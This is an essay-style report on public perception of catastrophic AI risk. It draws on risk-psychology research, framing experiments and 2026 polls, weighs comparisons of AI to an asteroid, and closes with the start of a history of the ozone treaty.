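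In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei's September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares in November. Karpf also argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei takes banks' resident supervisors as his model, but banks tolerate them because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for a fraction of what its staff earn may end up applying for jobs there.

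One reply is that a warning against one's own interest can be credible evidence. Companies rarely volunteer that their product might kill everyone, and an executive who didn't believe it would normally have good reason to keep quiet. The warning is stronger evidence when the speaker gives up more to make it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before the company went public, so he had little to gain from exaggerating. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right. Several journalists complained that he had offered no documents or specific examples of wrongdoing.

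The cost to Amodei is less clear, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise its power. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay and the waiting period, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not see the announcement as a disaster for the business.

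Some of the companies' claims also serve their interests more than others. Amodei deserves some credit for candour when he says that AI could cause a catastrophe, because saying so invites regulation and lawsuits. His claim that stopping is infeasible and that a careful company should stay in the lead supports the policy that makes Anthropic the most money. He may be right about both, but only the first claim is more credible for going against his company's interests. To judge the second, outsiders need evidence that does not depend on his word, such as how quickly rivals could replace Anthropic and whether they would stop if it did.

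## How do people judge risks that others make and impose?

AI developers choose to run a risk that most people facing it have not chosen. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

Starr used accident records, rather than surveys, to infer how much danger a society will accept in return for a benefit. He assumed that these records reflect people's preferences and that the preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. For each activity, he compared the death rate with an estimate of the benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, by what people spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by what they added to people's income. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities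 as from involuntary ones. In both groups, the accepted risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with roughly the 1.8 power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so they did not differ by a constant factor such as 1,000.

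The involuntary curve rested on only four points: driving, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had given natural hazards no benefit, so their position on the chart was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output instead and got about $100. With so few points, moving one that far could change the whole curve. Starr had warned about the limits of his method, but people who cited him often left the warnings out.

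Accident records also show only what people put up with. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant because the rent is low may not have accepted the danger, or even know about it. Even if Starr was right about voluntary risks, his distinction would class both AI and asteroids as involuntary for most people. He counted natural hazards as involuntary, and most people have no more say over a developer's next model than over an asteroid.

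### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people from Oregon's League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, ranging from food colouring and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure in 2013 with few changes, and describe it in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

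Some participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. Other participants scored the benefits the same way. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item should be. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk called for serious action, such as a law to restrict the activity.

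Participants also rated each item on nine scales. Five covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it harms them, how well they understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent the harm. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills many people at once, how much dread it causes, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. People tended to rate new risks as poorly understood, for example. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions behind many related measurements, and identified two, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if people thought it catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. It scored high on unfamiliarity if they thought it new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later studies,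 dread also included lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

Slovic reported in a 1987 review in *Science* that the higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Unfamiliarity was less closely related to either preference. In the 1978 study, voluntariness by itself had a surprisingly weak relationship with how risky an item seemed. The correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

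In *Rating the Risks*, an early report on this line of research, three groups of lay people and a group of experts all rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. The experts still judged it much less risky than most lay people did, because their idea of risk closely followed the number of deaths in an average year. Lay people gave more weight to how bad a disaster could be. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening that year. Experts cannot judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting deaths in past years, because no such catastrophe has happened.

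### Do people want the biggest risks reduced most?

For the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited Americans online and kept the answers of 75 who had read the instructions properly. These participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon group had 35 years earlier, with a correlation of 0.83. The same two dimensions appeared, but lack of control was now associated mainly with dread, and voluntariness equally with both.

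But one of the most important findings from 1978 was not replicated. The Oregon participants had wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greatest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two halves of the group. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. The table shows some of the odder results. The last column gives each half's average answer, and a figure below 1 means that people would have accepted more risk.

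| Item | How risky it seemed | Dread (1 to 7) | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.4 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.6 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 2.2 | 7.1 to 12.1 |

On average, participants wanted skiing made about ten times safer but were content with handguns as they are, which is hard to believe of Americans generally. A few extreme answers may have distorted the averages, since one half of the group had only 33 people. The share of judgements that an item should be safer fell from 50% to 26%, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people may have become more tolerant because many of these activities are safer than they were in 1978. Some participants may also have thought handguns very dangerous and still opposed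 restricting them. Whatever the reason, persuading people that a risk is large may not be enough to make them want it reduced.

In 2013, unfamiliarity did not make risks seem larger. People gave the highest risk scores to hazards they dreaded but understood fairly well. This is partly because the familiar hazards on the list included deadly ones, such as handguns and smoking, while the obscure ones included food colouring, which is mostly harmless. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI will seem dangerous just because it is new.

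Critics have objected that researchers in this field usually analyse average ratings. Averages can form a neat pattern even if few individuals think that way, a problem Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge. Their participants agreed only moderately about which risks were greatest. The researchers also chose both the hazards and the scales. All 30 hazards were things people do or make, so the ratings cannot show whether people judge natural hazards differently.

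### The same harm from a different cause

Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. Both misfortunes in a pair had the same outcome, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. In every pair, more people preferred the natural cause than the artificial one. On average, 56% of answers favoured the natural cause, 14% favoured the artificial one and the rest were neutral. When the outcome was a town's forced evacuation, 115 people preferred a volcano as the cause and 9 preferred a power plant accident.

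Of the 185 participants, 97 showed a statistically significant preference for harm from natural causes, and none showed a significant preference the other way. Fear alone did not explain this preference. Participants found lightning scarier than a downed power line by 127 to 27, but by 86 to 28 they would still rather be burned by the lightning.

Their views on fairness followed a different pattern, as they thought the artificial version was more unfair in five pairs and the natural version in four. Almost everyone (174 people to 3) thought lung cancer was more unfair when it came from genes than from smoking, and most who had a view thought a sunburn from the beach was more unfair than one from a tanning bed. Smokers and tanning-bed users choose their risks. Participants also thought deaths from carbon monoxide poisoning, a risk that victims usually don't choose, were more unfair than deaths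 in a heat wave. So how unfair a harm seems may depend more on whether the victim chose the risk than on whether nature caused it.

A second group of 91 people felt more outrage at the artificial cause in seven of the ten pairs. But outrage did not fully explain the preference for natural causes, and ten pairs were too few to measure its contribution well. The paired causes also differed in other ways. A stabbing, unlike a dog bite, involves an attacker who means harm, so people may have been reacting partly to malice.

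Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, gave the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, different causes. Across four experiments, people judged the same harm more negatively when humans had caused it. They also rated nuclear power worse than solar power when given identical risk information. The feelings a hazard aroused accounted for the difference in how people judged its consequences.

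Siegrist and Sütterlin regard it as a bias to react more strongly to harm caused by people than to equal harm caused by nature, because equal harms should count equally in a cost-benefit analysis. That seems right for judging how bad the harm is, but the cause also helps show whether it will happen again and who could prevent it. A government can discourage the next oil spill by fining the company responsible for the last one, but it can't use fines to prevent storms. Someone who reacts more strongly to the company's spill may therefore be responding to a relevant difference.

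People also say they would pay more to repair damage that humans caused. According to Rudski and colleagues, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors found in 1993 that environmental emergencies upset people more if humans were to blame. *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*, by Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues, reports a field experiment in the Netherlands in which people offered to pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than problems caused by nature. The researchers called this the outrage effect. They found no support for the hypothesis that a sense of moral responsibility affects how much people will pay. People offered less when the survey included measures designed to make hypothetical answers more realistic, so the sums people name in hypothetical surveys are probably too high.

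In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, Siegrist and Berthold (2024) suggest a cultural explanation for some of these attitudes. They surveyed 531 people in Germany, where the Romantic movement portrayed nature as pure and benevolent. On a six-point scale, participants rated the risk of four man-made hazards, such as pesticides and artificial sweeteners, at 3.8 on average. Four hazards with little human interference, such as lightning and falls on mountain hikes, averaged 3.1. The two groups of hazards did not have matching outcomes, so this gap is weaker evidence than the experiments provide. But people with a more Romantic view of nature tended to see more risk in the man-made hazards, and this link was stronger than for the other four. The effect of a human cause may therefore be smaller where people have a less Romantic view of nature.

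### A hundred deaths and a thousand

People who warn about AI often stress that it could kill everyone, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement did. It is unclear how much the size of the death toll adds to people's fear. In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) gave each person one of three forecasts, that a danger would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

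In the first experiment, 83 Spanish students rated their fear of a deadly disease. Fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, a moderate effect of 0.64 standard deviations, but it did not rise between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The pattern was the same for a factory accident and for an earthquake, though each of those experiments had only 30 participants. In another experiment, about a third of the 254 German participants rated how upset they would be at losing money instead. Those asked about €1,000 expected to be clearly more upset than those asked about €100, so people were not treating all large numbers alike.

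Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think the size of people's social circles explains why fear peaks at about 100 deaths. Losing that many people could mean losing nearly everyone one knows, which might have been fatal for early humans. The researchers asked 86 Americans how many deaths it would take to frighten them as much as possible. The median answer was 100, and the group's median social circle was 77 people. However, people with larger circles did not reliably name larger numbers, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

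No scenario in these experiments involved more than 1,000 deaths, so applying the results to extinction is a guess. If the pattern holds, a warning that AI could kill everyone may frighten people barely more than a warning that it could kill a hundred people in their own town. The extinction warning is also harder to believe, so it might even have less effect. But fear is only one reason to act, and someone equally afraid of two disasters can still think it much more important to prevent the one that would end humanity.

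The location of the deaths mattered too. When 90 German students read about a disease in Egypt, they reported little fear whether it would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 Egyptians. A warning about AI that describes deaths in distant countries may therefore frighten people less than one about their own community, even if the distant toll is much larger.

### Where AI fits, and for whom

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as new and hard to control, which would make it the kind of hazard people fear. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups based on their answers to nine questions about AI in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. They labelled 29% "Extreme Alarm" and 43% "Concerned Pragmatists", and the other two groups were less worried or ambivalent. People who were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers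 as more serious, so some of their concern may come from a general tendency to worry rather than from anything particular to AI.

Familiarity with AI seems to make people more relaxed about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several studies in which people who knew more about AI, or had used it more, saw lower risks or supported it more. Autonomous weapons were an exception in one of these studies. More than a billion people now use AI, and everyday experience may be making it less frightening while the systems become more powerful.

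These surveys did not use the nine scales from 1978, so the table's placements of a large asteroid and a frontier AI catastrophe are rough judgements. Its entries for nuclear power are actual ratings from 2013.

| Scale | Nuclear power, 2013 | Large asteroid | Frontier AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | Involuntary for everyone | Voluntary for developers, involuntary for most others |
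| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 4.4 | Immediate on impact | Unclear |
| Understood (1) or not (7) by those exposed | 3.6 | Fairly well understood | Poorly understood |
| Understood (1) or not (7) by scientists | 2.5 | Well understood | Poorly understood |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) by personal care | 2.2 | Uncontrollable | Uncontrollable for most people |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | Old | New |
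| Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) | 6.0 | Many at once | Many at once |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.3 | Probably dreaded | Dreaded by those who take it seriously |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.7 | Fatal | Fatal |

An asteroid and an AI catastrophe look much alike on the scales that make up dread. They differ more in familiarity and in whether anyone chose the risk. The control scale covers only what an individual can do through skill or care, not whether a government could stop the danger at its source, which is possible for AI but not for an asteroid.

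AI developers choose the risk and stand to gain most from it. Their investors also choose it, although someone whose pension fund owns Alphabet shares may profit a little without having chosen the risk. Users choose only some of the risks. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice accepts the chance of a wrong answer and can stop asking, but giving up the chatbot would not protect that person from the next system a developer builds. People who never use AI face the same danger and may get little in return.

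Skiers can accept a high risk without imposing it on people who stay at home, but developers who accept a risk of extinction impose the same risk on everyone. Taken literally, Starr's ratio of 1,000 would mean that if developers accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, the public would accept only 1 in 10,000. The ratio is too unreliable to use in this way, but at any ratio above 1, the public would accept less risk than the developers do. Unless someone restrains the developers, the public bears whatever risk they are willing to take.

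The public might still tolerate an imposed risk if the benefits are large. In 2013, people rated less voluntary activities as generally more beneficial. Electric power had the highest benefit score, at 86, although people rated its risks as slightly more involuntary than voluntary. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies may be more willing to impose a risky technology on their members when it is very useful. If AI comes to seem as indispensable as electricity, people may object less to having its risks imposed on them.

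### Does an asteroid give people less reason to act?

People react more strongly to harm that humans cause, so comparing AI to an asteroid might weaken their demand for action. The comparison leaves out who is responsible and the unfairness of one group profiting from a danger to another. The experiments give some support to this idea. In the Dutch study, simply attributing the harm to nature reduced how much people would pay.

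But the comparison keeps the features most closely tied to dread. An asteroid strike is catastrophic, fatal and beyond any individual's control, and in Slovic's account these features make people want a risk reduced. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that drafts emails might dread it more after hearing it compared to an asteroid. People also want action on natural hazards, as the Pew survey on asteroid defence showed. And when Galesic and Garcia-Retamero asked how many deaths would cause the greatest fear, the answers did not depend on whether the cause was an earthquake, a disease or a factory accident.

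The experiments on causes also tested something slightly different from the effect of comparing AI to a natural hazard. Participants judged harms that really had different causes, such as lightning and a power line, whereas someone who hears that AI is like an asteroid still knows that companies build it. The researchers measured preferences, feelings and willingness to pay for repairs, not whether people wanted to restrain whoever caused the harm. A person can be angry about an oil spill and donate to the clean-up but still oppose a ban on drilling.

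Comparing AI risk to an asteroid may therefore change the kind of action people want more than it reduces how much they want action. People who picture an asteroid may think of money and engineers rather than rules and penalties for companies.

However, people who are angry at a culprit won't necessarily support a good remedy. Siegrist and Berthold found that Germans with a more Romantic view of nature were more willing to support climate measures even if the measures would have no measurable effect. People who are angry at AI companies might similarly be satisfied with a penalty that hurts the companies without making their systems safer.

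## Which descriptions of AI risk move the public, and toward what?

People who warn about AI in public mostly describe it as a natural disaster, a race between nations, a hazardous product, or a choice society has yet to make. Each description makes a different remedy seem obvious.

Someone who describes AI as a natural disaster holds nobody responsible for it. Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid in 2023, hoping to prompt a rescue effort. Others treat AI as a force of nature and conclude that nobody can do much about it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause, but said "I don't think it's going to happen". Tegmark's comparison is more hopeful, since people can deflect an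 asteroid, but both comparisons leave out the option of not building the AI.

Politicians who describe AI development as a race between nations usually blame the rival country and want to go faster. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that officials and AI firms strategically use national security to argue against regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some ideas about AGI became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that it was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. People who believe all this can want to build AI sooner even if they are very afraid of it.

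The other two descriptions both appear in a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark heads, launched in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and some of the signatories' comments. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and until it had "strong public buy-in". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, described a shared choice when he complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, treated AI more like a product that needs safety checks. He called the proposal simply a requirement for "adequate safety measures" on a technology that its own developers think could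 cause extinction.

| Description | Who is responsible | Remedy that seems natural | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Nobody | Money and engineers, or resignation if it seems unstoppable | Tegmark in 2023; industry witnesses in the Senate |
| Race between nations | The rival country | Faster development and lighter regulation | Cruz; some AI firms |
| Hazardous product | The firms that make it | Safety standards, outside testing and liability | Russell; Coxon, when he resigned |
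| Shared choice | Governments and the public, as well as the firms | A prohibition or delay until people agree | The Future of Life Institute |

Americans who are asked what AI is like give more varied answers. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped most of them under 20 headings, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Even those who chose a thief were accusing the machine rather than the company behind it. But participants were asked how AI works, so their answers don't show how they picture an AI catastrophe.

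### What happens when researchers change the wording

Nobody seems to have tested the asteroid comparison directly. Experiments on AI have varied other things, such as how frightening the message is. The comparison might change which remedy people prefer, as metaphors did in earlier experiments on crime that Cheng and colleagues describe. People who read that crime was a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who read that it was a "beast".

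Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still thought the immediate harms much more likely.

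An older experiment used the race with China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short articles:

- A security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning, but appealed to the good of all people.

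Only Musk's article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, but did not clearly increase support for cooperating with China. So hearing about a race can make people want less of it. Hawking's appeal to common humanity, the closest of the three to Reagan's speech about aliens, changed little. The speaker and the appeal both differed, so it is hard to know why only Musk's warning had a clear effect. The survey also took place years before ChatGPT, so people might respond differently now.

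Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. The 1,063 Americans in the study saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

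Several of these researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public. They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations, and it measured only relative appeal, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower the theme's result. A line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did this to the mental health theme. However, the researchers found that the theme usually mattered more than the wording.

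Good news can change opinions about policy too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI.

### Do people blame the developer anyway?

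Leaving companies out of a warning may not matter much if people blame them anyway. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged who had caused a harm involving AI. They held the AI's developer causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main cause. They judged a developer that had ignored its safety tests for profit about as harshly as one that had never run any.

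Adding the developer to the story made people judge the human user less harshly but barely changed their view of the AI. Unlike the stories in these experiments, the asteroid comparison doesn't mention a developer, and someone who hears it may or may not think of OpenAI without prompting.

Some people may need help to see what developers do. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, including one in which a cook asked it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants readily recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began with developers' decisions, such as how they collected their data.

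When Li and colleagues asked who should address the risks, many participants named government and industry, but also users and the public. People may think differently about who should pay for harm after it happens. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

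### What the public thought of the September warnings

In September 2026, Coxon resigned and the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Most Americans took the danger seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, drew a similar conclusion from a Politico poll.

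More detailed polls followed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) on 8 October. Mousicos (2026) reported another at the end of October in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The table compares them with the poll the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 call.

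| Poll of Americans | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Superintelligence | 64% said nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI as a threat to human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% in favour, 9% against |
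| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | What US companies should do | 30% said stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% said slow down |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Pace of development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reported by Mousicos, October 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half of voters opposed |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, also found a preference for slowing down over stopping. Support for a prohibition therefore probably depends on how pollsters describe it. Tegmark overstated his own institute's poll when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% backed the current state of unregulated development. The other 95% would include anyone who was undecided or wanted to win the race under a few light rules.

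Americans believed the warnings but didn't trust the people who gave them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The September warnings may have confirmed existing worries more than they created new ones.

Describing AI as a race with China seems to have persuaded politicians more than voters. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China.

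The asteroid comparison also leaves out the danger that worries more people. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An asteroid resembles the second danger in some ways but not the first, because no one uses an asteroid to harm people.

### Did the warnings distract from other harms?

Some journalists were much less impressed than the public. Ball complained that the press had hardly examined where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who build AI know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that technology companies have taught people to see technical progress as a law of nature. On this view, describing AI as a natural disaster helps the companies,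 although Tegmark used the same description to argue for restraining them.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She added that the people who profit from AI would probably profit from investment in AI safety too. An earlier editorial in *Nature*, discussed in the 2024 article *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm.

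Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether reading about existential threats from AI distracts people from its immediate harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as keen for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, so they seem able to worry about both.

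But Lennard was mainly accusing executives of changing the subject, and a survey of readers can't show whether they did. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures limited time. If a committee spends its only AI hearing of the year on extinction, it won't hold one on data centres that year, however much voters care about them.

### From worry to a petition

A person can worry about AI and support a law to slow it down without ever mentioning either to a politician. Worry and support do seem to go together, though. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support this, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support it. These are correlations,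 so they don't show that frightening someone would change their views on policy.

Some people support AI safety standards without worrying about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, and 25% were not concerned about human survival. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of adults were in both groups. Some of them may have been worried about jobs, fraud or their children instead.

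*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey data, found that interest in AI and awareness of it did not translate directly into support for regulation. People's views on whether current policy was adequate mattered more. Campaigners might therefore do better to explain what the law doesn't cover than how AI works.

Getting people to act is harder. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Even the winning message about jobs may not lead to political action, since people in focus groups often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Years of warnings about extinction had not prompted even a small action like searching online for "AI regulation". Searches stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported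 on suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were about a product, with identifiable victims and a company that a family could sue.

### The case for the asteroid

Everyone knows that a big enough asteroid could cause human extinction, so comparing AI to one conveys the scale of the danger in a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's statement was just as short, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it. But 23% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought people would keep it under control. The asteroid comparison would not answer either objection, because it shows how bad the outcome would be without explaining why it might happen.

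The comparison also avoids blaming anyone, and blame might harden opposition. Worry about AI currently crosses party lines in the United States, and attacking the companies could turn it into another partisan dispute about business and regulation. But only 24% of Americans have at least some trust in AI leaders, so most voters seem unlikely to defend them. Avoiding blame probably matters more for campaigners who want the executives' support, as the Center for AI Safety did.

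There is less evidence that a shared threat would unite rivals. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study in which 42 people read about a national conflict driven by AI. Afterwards, their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would jointly pause AI development rose from 13% to 19%. The change was small, the sample was tiny, and participants were predicting what governments would do rather than saying what they would support themselves. The scenario also involved a conflict between countries rather than a threat to all of them, such as an asteroid.

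Researchers could test the asteroid comparison fairly easily. They could tell all participants that experts put the risk from AI at 10%, then compare that risk to an asteroid for one group and to a dangerous product for another. They could ask both groups how worried they were and whether they would rather fund safety research or restrict AI companies, then offer them a real petition to sign. If the asteroid group was just as worried but less willing to restrict the companies, the asteroid comparison would be steering people towards the wrong remedy. If the two groups gave the same answers, campaigners could worry much less about which comparison they use.

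## Why did countries stop making ozone-depleting chemicals?

In the 1970s a small number of companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The companies made money from CFCs and spent years disputing the danger, but they gave up almost all production under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Unlike asteroid defence, the treaty required the people who produced a global danger to stop producing it.

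CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything, which made them ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Because they hardly react, they also last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine (NOAA, 2026). A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica, where clouds that form in extreme cold turn chlorine into more reactive forms. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

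### From a warning to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the first warning about CFCs in *Nature* in 1974. They had worked out from the chemistry that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet observed any loss caused by them.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called this an unproven theory. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. American shoppers began avoiding spray cans before that evidence was in, and sales fell sharply. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays, and a few other countries did the same. The European Community did less. In 1980 it told its members to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by at least 30% from the 1976 level, and it capped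 production capacity well above actual output.

Then the pressure to restrict CFCs eased. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. If brought to the pressure and temperature at ground level, the ozone overhead would once have formed a layer about 3 millimetres thick, but by then it would have formed one less than 2 millimetres thick. No model had predicted this loss, because the models left out the reactions that take place on stratospheric clouds.

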